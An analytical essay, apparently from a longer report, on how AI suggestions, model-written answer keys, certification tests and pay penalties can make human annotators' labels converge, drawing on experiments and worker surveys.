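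This is good evidence that suggestions can hold back people who have improved at a task, but it comes from sentences chosen because the AI was unsure of them. Jain and colleagues report that across the full set, including the many sentences the AI was confident about, people with AI help did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone. An annotation firm that shows suggestions on every item should expect something between these results, depending on how good its model and annotators are.

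Beck and colleagues looked more closely at which wrong suggestions people catch. They asked 2,784 crowd workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the suggestions to control the errors. Four of the seven figures used to score each worker were wrong.

People noticed 82% of spelling mistakes and invented figures, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules to spot. If five people each had a 31% chance of catching such an error and judged independently, a majority would approve the wrong figure about 82% of the time. A panel's approval is therefore weak evidence that a suggestion is correct when checking it requires a rule most members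 haven't grasped.

These failures can't be attributed entirely to deference to the AI, because every worker saw a suggestion and there was no unaided group for comparison. In one table, workers erred by rejecting a correct suggestion. The AI's figure for the phone maker BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because that required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Those who rejected it were confused by the rules.

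The researchers also required some people to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These people rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or the task was too hard. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong also made no difference, although one might expect a poor start to make people suspicious.

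Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. The sceptics among them rejected more correct figures, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. A panel of both enthusiasts and sceptics would probably disagree more than a panel of enthusiasts alone, and some of that disagreement would protect it against the model's mistakes.

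AI suggestions can still be useful for some annotation tasks. *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's (2025) doctoral thesis, describes a related project in which non-experts reviewed a language model's emissions figures, which greatly reduced the experts' workload. This approach suits tasks where an expert can establish the right value for a sample and check what the reviewers missed, but there is no equivalent check when annotators judge whether a joke is hateful.

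### Annotators who consult a chatbot in secret

Annotators can also get a model's answer on their own, as did the OpenAI contractors who lost their work for using AI. One contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

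These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Dismissals wouldn't give a reliable count either, because they include only people who got caught. In *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a HuffPost Greece article relaying interviews from New Scientist, an AI trainer identified as Alice says that only the most careless are caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing.

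According to Cox, reviewers look for repetitive words, telltale punctuation and work finished very quickly. Those clues can help with a written critique of a chatbot's answer. They are much less useful when the annotator only chooses the better of two answers, because there is no writing to inspect and anyone can wait before choosing. Another trainer in the New Scientist interviews, who later policed colleagues, described software that took screenshots at random moments. The screenshots sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab, but they wouldn't catch someone using it on a phone.

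A few annotators who secretly use a chatbot can have a large influence on majority labels. If one annotator in five copies the same chatbot, about 26% of five-person panels will contain at least two of them, and one more matching vote will give the chatbot's label a majority. Using different chatbots might not restore much variety. In the New York experiment, GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, while neither matched the unaided human majority with an F1 above 0.47. Annotators who copied GPT-4 could therefore agree more with those who copied Llama than with colleagues who labelled unaided.

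Some annotators use a chatbot to work out what the firm wants. A trainer called Carol told New Scientist that she first asked AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, and later ran everything through it. If a firm tested annotators against an answer key written by a model, people like Carol might score higher than careful colleagues who disagreed with the model. The firm would record their agreement with the key as skill and would have no sign that their answers came from a chatbot.

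Low agreement isn't proof of honest work either. A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox they sometimes chose answers at random, or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. Such labels would make a panel look more varied without adding any real opinions. A firm could estimate how much annotators secretly copy from chatbots by having some work under supervision without chatbots and comparing their labels with those of colleagues working remotely on the same items.

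### Judging first, or seeing only the evidence

The simplest way to limit anchoring is to have annotators record a label before they see the model's answer. Jain and colleagues cite research in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. Comparing labels from before and after also shows how many the model's answer changed. If 40 of 100 annotators call a post harmless and only 15 still do after seeing the answer, project staff can ask the 25 who switched why they did. They can then keep the first labels as evidence of what people thought and use the second where a fact or an explanation has corrected a mistake.

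When annotators have to judge an item before they see the model's answer, the answer comes too late to save them time. A firm that uses suggestions mainly for speed therefore has little reason to require this on every item. It could still ask for unaided labels on a random sample, which would be enough to measure how far the suggestions were shifting the other labels.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Duolingo, the language-learning company, to infer a speaker's age, sex or diet from a short sentence in one of eleven languages. Someone who says "my grandchildren are playing", for example, is probably elderly. To reduce anchoring, the main annotators gave their labels before anyone considered the model's. The project did not compare this order with the reverse, so it does not show whether labelling first reduces anchoring.

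It also shows how a model can influence labels without appearing on the annotator's screen. GPT-4o helped find patterns in earlier labels, which language experts reviewed and turned into new guidelines, so even an annotator who judges every sentence alone applies rules that the model helped to shape. Labels made under the new rules sometimes differed greatly from the old ones. Agreement on a speaker's sex had a kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Experts had the final say over the guidelines, so these changes don't necessarily reflect the model's output.

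Later checks can bring the model's influence back more directly. In the Duolingo project, a senior expert reviewed some cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, along with a random sample. If reviewers look only at disagreements on yes-or-no labels, every correction moves the data toward the model, and reviewers never see the mistakes that the annotator and model share. Random checks reduce this problem. Gao and colleagues also kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

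The alternative is to show annotators evidence without a verdict, as the most successful version of the fact-checking assistant did. For the sarcastic post about banning immigrants, the tool could show the rest of the thread but not the model's label. Annotators who misread the post could then correct themselves, and those who understood the joke but still found it harmful could say so.

Evidence can also mislead, since the model selects which quotes or messages to show, and a one-sided selection would push all the annotators in the same direction. Evidence helps less when people already have the relevant facts and disagree about values. The benefit also may not last, since the fact-checkers, once experienced, gained nothing measurable from the quotes that had helped them earlier.

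Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or some alternative answers alongside its suggestion. But in the fact-checking study, people relied too heavily on wrong verdicts that came with a confidence level. Showing alternatives reduced this over-reliance. When workers saw one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, wrong verdicts no longer lowered their accuracy, but they were no more accurate than unaided workers. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help.

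A project can also divide the work so that people never see the model's verdicts. Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of unaided workers otherwise. The combined labels were right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Showing the workers quotes raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

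Dividing the work this way has a more serious weakness for contested judgments, because the AI's confidence measures how consistently it reaches the same verdict. A model can label an affectionate use of a slur as hateful every time. The project would then send that post to no annotators, so those who knew what the word meant could not disagree with the label.

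## Whether a model's influence lasts after the training ends

An annotator may practise for a week on an answer key written by a model, pass the entrance test, and then label posts using only the guidelines and a form, without seeing the model's answers again. If the practice made her more careful, her later labels will be better, but if it taught her to read posts the way the model does, she will repeat the model's mistakes. A firm that checked only for suggestions on her screen would not detect this influence.

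### What a trainee could learn from a model's answers

The model in the earlier example reads sarcasm literally, so it calls some harmless jokes hateful. Suppose it also misses coded insults and calls those posts harmless, and that overall it uses the label "hateful" more often than most people would. An annotator labels practice posts one at a time and sees the model's answer after each.

An annotator trained to match a model's labels for hateful posts could learn the task itself. Most of the model's answers are right, so the feedback helps her notice when she skimmed a post or forgot a guideline, without teaching her to label sarcasm as hateful. She could instead learn the model's decision rule, including its mistakes, and start taking jokes literally and overlooking coded insults. Or she could learn only that "hateful" is usually the expected answer, and choose it more often whatever the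 post says. In each case, she would label new posts differently when working without the model.

| What she learned | Posts the model gets right | Jokes the model calls hateful | Coded insults the model calls harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | More correct labels | No shift toward "hateful" | No shift toward "harmless" |
| The model's rule | More correct labels | Shift toward "hateful" | Shift toward "harmless" |
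| Only that "hateful" is common | More correct on hateful posts, fewer on harmless ones | Shift toward "hateful" | Shift toward "hateful" |

To distinguish annotators who have learned the model's rule from those who have merely learned to say "hateful" more often, an experiment needs a model that makes mistakes in both directions. If the model errs only toward "hateful", both groups will make the same mistakes. Most of the relevant experiments used a model that erred mainly in one direction, so they are better evidence that annotators changed than of what they learned.

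### Feedback after the annotator's own label

The experiment closest to annotator training comes from Project Sidewalk, a website where volunteers look at street photographs and mark features that matter to wheelchair users, such as curb ramps and broken pavement. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a model that checks each label as soon as the volunteer places it. The model estimates whether the label is a mistake from clues such as the distance to the nearest junction and whether the volunteer zoomed in, without using the photograph itself. If the label is probably a mistake, the volunteer sees a box with an "are you sure?" question, a tip (for example, not to mark driveways as curb ramps) and an option to view common errors. The volunteer then keeps or deletes the label.

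Li and colleagues recruited 34 people who had never used the site and gave half of them the warnings. Everyone did a five-minute tutorial and labelled the same eight routes. In the group with warnings, 89% of labels were correct, compared with 64% in the other group. Curb ramps accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in wrong labels. The group without warnings placed 487 wrong curb ramp labels, and the group with warnings placed 23. Much of the gain may therefore have come from one simple rule about driveways.

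All participants also took a quiz, without warnings, before and after the session. They picked out the correct pictures for each type of label. Scores rose by 1.35 points in the group that had worked without warnings and by 1.31 in the group that had worked with them. On this measure the tool added nothing to ordinary practice, although Li and colleagues describe it as improving workers' knowledge. The result is not conclusive, because with 17 people in each group the true difference could be about a point in either direction. Recognising a curb ramp in a chosen picture is also easier than finding one in a street, and each person received only about ten warnings.

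Only 36% of the warnings about obstacles and 38% of those about damaged surfaces identified real mistakes. This gives a rough test of whether people deferred to the warnings, because obeying the false alarms would have meant deleting many correct labels. Yet the groups with and without warnings left similar numbers of correct labels for obstacles (298 with warnings and 309 without) and surfaces (249 and 243). A warning that prompts people to recheck a label without supplying an alternative may leave them freer to disagree than an answer key does.

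People responded differently when the feedback was a full answer. In one experiment in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Fifty people first judged 150 groups alone. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the AI called about 65% of them sad.

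People switched their answers about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. More importantly, their first answers also changed. They gave these before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they can't have been copying it. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of the groups of faces sad. With the AI, their first answer was "sad" for 50.7% of the first 50 groups and 61.4% of the last 50. But the AI mostly erred by answering "sad", so we can't tell from the overall percentages whether people had learned to read faces as it did or just to guess "sad" more often.

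When other participants' answers replaced the AI's, people's first answers didn't become significantly more biased. Part of the reason was who people thought the answers came from. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the AI's answers came from another person, the share of "sad" answers in the last block was 55.3% instead of 61.4%. When they told people that human answers came from an AI, the share was 54.6%. A firm that hid that a model wrote its answer key might therefore weaken the model's influence without removing it, although annotators would probably give answers attributed to an expert panel more weight than these participants gave a stranger's.

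The answers themselves also mattered. Glickman and Sharot suggest that an AI's judgments are less noisy than people's, which makes any bias in them easier to learn. If so, annotators could learn a model's consistent mistakes more easily than the differing mistakes of a panel of experts.

The same paper provides the strongest evidence that such feedback can improve people's judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. When the algorithm was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. When it overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the accurate algorithm reduced errors by 3.6 points and the biased one raised estimates by about 5, roughly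 a fifth of its bias.

People who worked with the accurate algorithm learned something about the task, so their estimates would probably have become more alike for a good reason. Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. Asking annotators whether training has changed their judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

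In both experiments, the algorithm was still in use when people gave these answers. They knew its next answer would appear in a few seconds and had no other guide to the truth, so it was sensible to lean toward it. People might stop doing so once the algorithm was gone.

### Errors that continue after the model is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether a model's influence lasts. They invented a disease and showed people pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the opposite. The rule was easy to apply, and everyone practised it first. A simulated AI then labelled each sample for some participants. Its labels were right except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, which it always labelled as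 if most cells were dark.

In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI got 35% of these 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% for those without it. After the researchers switched off the AI, the people who had used it still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others.

In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate on 40/60 samples hardly fell after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%. A second group worked without the AI first, so that they could build up experience, but they still went from getting 7% of the samples wrong on their own to 37% once the AI began giving them labels. About four in five participants across both groups noticed that the AI made mistakes.

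Vicente and Matute suggest that people who have relied on an AI may need time to start paying full attention again, or that they may have adopted a new cut-off for what counts as positive. The second explanation better fits the results for samples that were exactly half dark and half light. The AI had never labelled any of these, and the rule gave no answer for them. In the last experiment, people who had used the AI treated them as mostly dark 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it. In the earlier experiment, the figures were 58% and 43%. Inattention would explain careless mistakes, but it would not obviously push people's guesses in the AI's direction.

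The design can't show whether people had learned the AI's rule or had come to favour one answer in general. The AI's mistakes all went the same way, and a person who leans toward "mostly dark" when unsure will also misjudge the 40/60 samples first. In either case, the change affected only the close calls, since hardly anyone misjudged the clearer samples.

The paper's claim that such influence lasts "in the long term" goes beyond this evidence, because participants worked without the AI immediately after working with it. They also saw the AI's label above the sample while deciding, as in pre-annotation, so they had more opportunity to stop examining the sample than trainees who must answer before seeing the model's prediction. On the other hand, they had an explicit rule that contradicted the AI, while annotators judging whether a joke is hateful usually have no rule that definite.

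Glickman and Sharot found a similar short-term effect on a question with no exact answer. They asked 100 people to choose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, then showed them pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. There was no such rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead. The researchers did not test how long the change lasted.

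Warnings reduce the effect on clear errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 198 people did a similar tissue task, and half of them first read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Once the AI was off, those who read the warning got about 14% of the critical samples wrong, compared with about 28% for the others. In a third experiment with 243 people, those who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than those who worked without the AI throughout.

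The warning had no detectable effect on the samples with no right answer. People treated these in line with the AI's bias 59% of the time with the warning and 66% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. But if the pattern holds, warning annotators that a model can be wrong will protect the items a project could have checked anyway, and do less for the contested ones, where homogenisation is the main concern.

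The follow-up paper also cites a workplace case. Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions, and Kwong's team believed the clinicians had worked out the model's criteria for themselves. A single case can't rule out other causes, but this one is closer to annotation work than a study using a fictional disease, because the clinicians were doing their own jobs and nobody had set out to teach them the model's rule.

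### A four-week study in which the model was always right

People's unaided judgment can also get worse when a model makes no mistakes for them to learn. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Sessions took place at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each one, participants rated four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, rated them again, and then rated four new items alone. The researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged.

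The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items that people discussed with it. But by the fourth week, accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Among these new items, accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed.

If participants had developed a growing habit of answering "real", they should have become more accurate on real items as they became less accurate on fakes. Their accuracy on real items did not improve, so the result looks more like falling vigilance than a learned bias toward "real". Eighteen of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to saying that it had taught them something, during the same weeks that the group's performance declined.

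The study had no group that did the sessions without a chatbot, so boredom, tiredness or harder items in later weeks could explain some or all of the decline. Of the original 105 participants, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks.

Accuracy at the beginning of each session is a better measure of lasting change, because two weeks had passed since participants last used the chatbot. It was 6.8 points lower in the fourth week than in the first, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions. They may be right, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting decline. An annotator who trains in the morning and labels in the afternoon has less time to recover than these participants did.

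The way a model gives feedback may affect how well people later judge without it. People tended to be better at spotting new fakes alone after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), and worse after conversations in which it asked how confident they were (−0.42). Rani and colleagues tested many such features of the conversations and did not assign them at random, so these correlations only suggest what to test in an experiment.

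### Why a model's own key can't expose its mistakes

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. People in an earlier trial had answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. For the first four, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far participants still followed the assistant.

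Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive in this case. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

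This study measured whether people accept advice that is in front of them, not how they judge alone afterwards. It matters for training because it shows that people need to get the right answer soon, from another source, to resist a wrong model.

Training toward a model-predicted standard removes that protection, because the feedback comes from the model. Suppose an annotator correctly labels four sarcastic posts harmless and is marked wrong each time because the model predicted otherwise. Her correct answers then give her evidence that she can't recognise hatred. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, but it is likely to be worse than giving no feedback, since she at least wouldn't be told that her correct labels were wrong. A firm could restore some of the protection by mixing in practice posts with independently established answers and telling trainees when the model gets them wrong.

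### Lasting influence doesn't always make people alike

A model can change people's judgments without making them converge. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with 199 people, those who had never used the AI got 5% of the 40/60 samples wrong, while those who had used it got 18% wrong after it was switched off. If each group's error rate was the same for every such sample, two people who had never used the AI would agree about 90% of the time, and two former users only about 70%. Former users would agree less often because some had adopted the AI's mistake and many had not.

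The evenly split samples show how a lasting influence could make people's judgments converge. In the last experiment, people who had not yet used the AI judged these samples mostly dark in 53% of their answers, so two people would agree about half the time. People who had used it did so in 74% of their answers, so two people would agree about 62% of the time. In the earlier experiment, the AI moved the share from 43% to 58%, which changed the majority answer but left agreement at about 51%. Whether a lasting influence increases agreement depends on people's initial judgments and how many of them absorb the influence.

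Learning from a model does not always make people more conventional, and it may widen their choices. Shin and colleagues found that Go players' moves became more novel after superhuman Go programs appeared. But a novel move is one that differs from earlier play, and players who all study the same programs could adopt the same new moves. The finding would count against homogenisation only if players also came to differ more from one another.

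Go players also have a check on what they learn from a program, because a bad habit will lose them games. Annotators usually lack such a check, and if they are graded against a model's answers, copying its habit of reading jokes literally will raise their scores.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained and certified annotators on a model's predictions and then measured how much their unaided labels varied. The closest studies suggest that some annotators would probably absorb a model's consistent mistakes, at least for a while, and that an accurate model would probably improve the work of others. These studies can't be used to estimate how many annotators would be affected in either way. Their participants were mostly students, online volunteers or crowd workers who spent between a few minutes and a few hours with a model, and nobody's job depended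 on matching it.

These studies also provide little evidence about contested judgments, because almost all the tasks had a right answer. This makes errors easy to count but leaves open what would happen to annotators who understand a slur or a joke and disagree with the model about it. They might hold on to their views more firmly than someone guessing at the colour of half a picture, or they might give them up more easily, since no biopsy or cell count could prove them right.

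How long any change lasts is the least certain part. Apart from the fake-news study, which had two-week gaps, these experiments tested people during or straight after their time with the model. The randomised comparison of a model's standard with a human one, described earlier, could settle this if the researchers retested annotators after a month, as Rosales Sánchez and colleagues did with people who had learned a human standard. Annotators would have to stop working to the model's standard for that month, because otherwise they would still be in training.

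## How certification tests and pay narrow a pool of annotators

Training can change how annotators judge, but their labels can also converge without any change in judgment. An entrance test may turn away people who disagree with the answer key, so those who remain agree more (selection). Annotators who get the work may also report the answer they think the firm wants, even if they disagree with it (compliance).

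### What a 20-item test does to 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job labelling posts as hateful or harmless. Of these, 600 match the firm's reference standard on 85% of items and 400 match it on 70%. The certification test has 20 items, and applicants need 16 matches to pass. For an applicant who matches each item with probability $p$, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

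About 83% of the first group (498 people) and 24% of the second (95 people) get the job, so the second group's share of the pool falls from 40% to 16%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the 400 matched less often. If the standard is right and they skimmed the posts, labels from the certified pool are correct 83% of the time, up from 79% among all applicants. When three annotators vote on each post, the majority's error rate falls from about 11% to 8%. The labels agree more because more of them are correct. The firm also turns away 102 people from the more accurate group, which is unfair to them but does little harm to the data.

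Now suppose the 400 are as careful as everyone else. One post in five is sarcastic, but the project shows posts without their threads, so a literal reading is also reasonable. The model that wrote the standard labelled these posts according to their literal meaning. The first group usually reads them literally too and matches the model on 85% of them, while the second group usually reads them as jokes and matches it on only 10%. On all other posts, both groups match the model 85% of the time. The second group's overall rate is still 70% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10), so if each test draws its items at random from all the posts, the same number of people in each group pass as before.

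| Labels that match the standard | All applicants | Certified annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 85% | 85% |
| Sarcastic posts | 55% | 73% |

The test has not changed how the pool labels ordinary posts. Applicants were almost evenly divided on the sarcastic ones, but a large majority of the annotators who passed share the model's reading. The pool's judgments have therefore become more homogeneous, even though no annotator has changed their mind about any post.

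A longer test would narrow the pool further. With 100 items and the same 80% pass mark, about 93% of the first group pass but fewer than 2% of the second, who end up as roughly 1% of the pool. Dissenters passed the shorter test by luck, and a longer test reduces the effect of luck, which is why test designers usually prefer long tests.

Who passes a certification test can depend heavily on who writes the answer key. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a study in which students and community members labelled Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago. The community members called more of the posts aggressive. If a test had used the students' labels as its key, it could have turned away the people who knew the neighbourhoods best. Using the community members' labels instead could have corrected students who missed local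 meanings, but it might also have excluded students who understood a post and found it less threatening.

### Who reaches the test, and which items they label

Some people are excluded before they can take a certification test. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation tasks require a desktop computer. Unpaid tests also favour people who can afford to work for nothing. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, 53% of 160 surveyed US data workers said they were not paid for time spent on qualification tests. These barriers change who does the work, but they don't necessarily make labels more alike, because age, gender and similar traits often predict people's labels poorly.

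Annotators also affect which items they label by skipping some. Most workers in the survey had target times for their tasks, and more than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short. Suppose six of ten annotators call a post hateful, and the other four see a joke but need longer to be sure. If two of those four run out of time and skip the post, the recorded split is six to two, and the share calling it hateful rises from 60% to 75%.

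Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised AI answers that they lacked the expertise to approve. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood instead. Discouraging skipping fills gaps in the data, but with labels from people who know less about the subject.

### How to separate selection from a change of mind

A firm that kept every applicant's labels could estimate how much of its annotators' convergence came from selection. In the example, before any training, 55% of all applicants' labels on sarcastic posts match the standard, compared with 73% among applicants who go on to pass. If those who pass match it on 80% after six months in the job, selection accounts for 18 points of the 25-point increase, and learning or compliance for the other 7.

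To measure the effect of selection, the firm would have to use posts that were not on the test. People who pass have usually had some luck on the test items, so those items would exaggerate the effect. The firm would also have to keep the labels of people who failed. Without those labels, it would miss the 18 points, or a manager might attribute them to the training course.

### When researchers wrote the answer key

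The developers of early chatbots screened annotators against researchers' judgments, not a model's. They were responding to low agreement between annotators and researchers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people chose the best of four texts, so guessing would have produced 25% agreement. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with paid annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

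Closer supervision seemed to help. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers gave annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept in contact with them. When choosing the better of two summaries, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The two projects' figures are not directly comparable, because guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement.

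A strict test built from close calls can reject someone as well qualified as the person who wrote it. If two researchers agree on 73% of items, and one takes a 20-item test based on the other's answers with a pass mark of 16, the chance of passing is only about one in three.

OpenAI used a formal screening test to choose annotators for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It mainly looked for people who agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better, though it also wanted a diverse group. *Decoding Alignment* found no similar information for GPT-4 and later work.

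Other projects used similar criteria. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement among annotators and agreement with experts as standard criteria. It also describes a project that started with "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts, then expanded the group in stages.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, which allows a rough check on whether screening made annotators more alike. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and the screened ones 72.6%, the reverse of what one would expect from the selection example. OpenAI didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and its test measured more than agreement, so the difference doesn't show that screening increases disagreement. But it is a reason not to assume that every screening test narrows a pool. A test on which even the researchers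 disagree allows more variety than one with a fixed answer key and a high pass mark.

### The employers' case for screening

Employers have to protect their data from people who don't read the items. *RLHF Deciphered* warns that noisy feedback can significantly harm the model trained on it, and some contractors have admitted to sabotage. A platform that let everyone in would also face organised fraud. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the platform cites scammers as the reason it says so little about suspensions.

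A client may also need annotators to apply its rule instead of their own. If a platform bans all slurs, including those used affectionately, an annotator who refuses to mark them is not doing the job, however good their reasons. The client can reasonably reject that annotator, provided it describes the resulting labels as applications of its policy and not as people's opinions about harm.

Collecting several labels for each item can provide some of the benefit of screening. In *Learning to summarize*, taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, while leaving out the workers who agreed less often did not help. Three labels cost about three times as much as one, which explains why firms prefer a test. But the extra labels also record how annotators disagreed, while screening leaves rejected applicants' opinions out of the data.

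### Why it can pay to give the expected answer

Suppose an annotator believes a sarcastic post is harmless but thinks the answer key probably says "hateful". She can't tell whether the post is a hidden test question. Let $h$ be the chance that it is, $q$ the chance that the key says "hateful", and $c$ the cost to her of a mismatch. Her honest label has an expected cost of $hqc$, and the label she thinks the firm wants has an expected cost of $h(1-q)c$. By complying, she saves

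$$hqc-h(1-q)c=h(2q-1)c$$

Workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, so a week's unpaid suspension would cost a typical worker $435. If each mismatch with the answer key raises the risk of such a suspension by one percentage point, the expected cost of a mismatch, $c$, is $4.35. Suppose one item in ten is a hidden test question, as in Qure.ai's system, and there is an 80% chance that the key says "hateful". An annotator who disagrees would then save 26 cents on average by answering "hateful" anyway, about a fifth of the $1.25 she would earn for a five-minute task.

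The one-point risk is an assumption, but under the formula the incentive to guess the key's answer disappears when $q$ is a half, because the annotator can't guess it better than chance. The incentive grows with the penalty, so it would be much stronger if annotators risked losing access to the work rather than the pay for one item.

Hiding the test questions stops annotators from being careful only when tested, but it also gives them a reason to follow the answer key's standard on every item, including the many that no one will check. The key can therefore influence labels for thousands of posts it doesn't cover.

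Selection strengthens this incentive. If the firm tests its certified annotators again with the same 16-out-of-20 pass mark, and everyone labels as before, the second group's share falls from 16% to 5%. Anyone in that group who wants to stay has good reason to give the expected answers. Once they do, nobody can tell from the records who agrees with those answers and who is only complying.

### What annotators report about penalties

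Munir and colleagues argue that much of the agreement in annotated data comes about this way. They searched all 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to narrow them to about 3,000. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 489 papers in full and kept 346. Three researchers grouped the findings into themes.

The review claims that consensus is often "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent". Annotators report that firms disapprove of subjective answers, and that departing from instructions leads to rejected payments and platform-wide penalties. According to the review, workers, particularly in the Global South, respond by suppressing their own views and guessing what the requester wants, which it calls performative alignment.

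The review covers 346 papers, but its passage on performative alignment cites three studies about guessing what the requester wants. It doesn't estimate how many annotators guess in this way or how many labels change as a result. The review also leaves out journals and work that has not been peer reviewed, which limits what it can show about current practice in industry.

One of the three is *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, who is also an author of the review. Between 2019 and 2021, they studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. They interviewed 55 people, 43 of them data workers, and analysed 210 sets of task instructions. Recurring features of the instructions included threats of bans and non-payment, arbitrary definitions of accuracy, and prompts to think about what the requester wanted. This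 is direct evidence of pressure to comply. Miceli and Posada found many of the platform workers through social media groups and personal referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks at two annotation companies, similarly found that the companies used briefings, guidelines and quality control to meet clients' demands. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowd workers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. It adds that workers tend to judge ambiguous items from the requester's standpoint, often without knowing much about the requester's goals.

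Workers in the United States describe similar pressures. AWU-CWA and TechEquity ran their survey between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the respondents. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of that group received no pay during the suspension. A GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target with almost no training. If the company measured that target on 20 items, a worker would have to match the answer key on all 20, and someone who matched it 85% of the time would do so only about once in 26 attempts.

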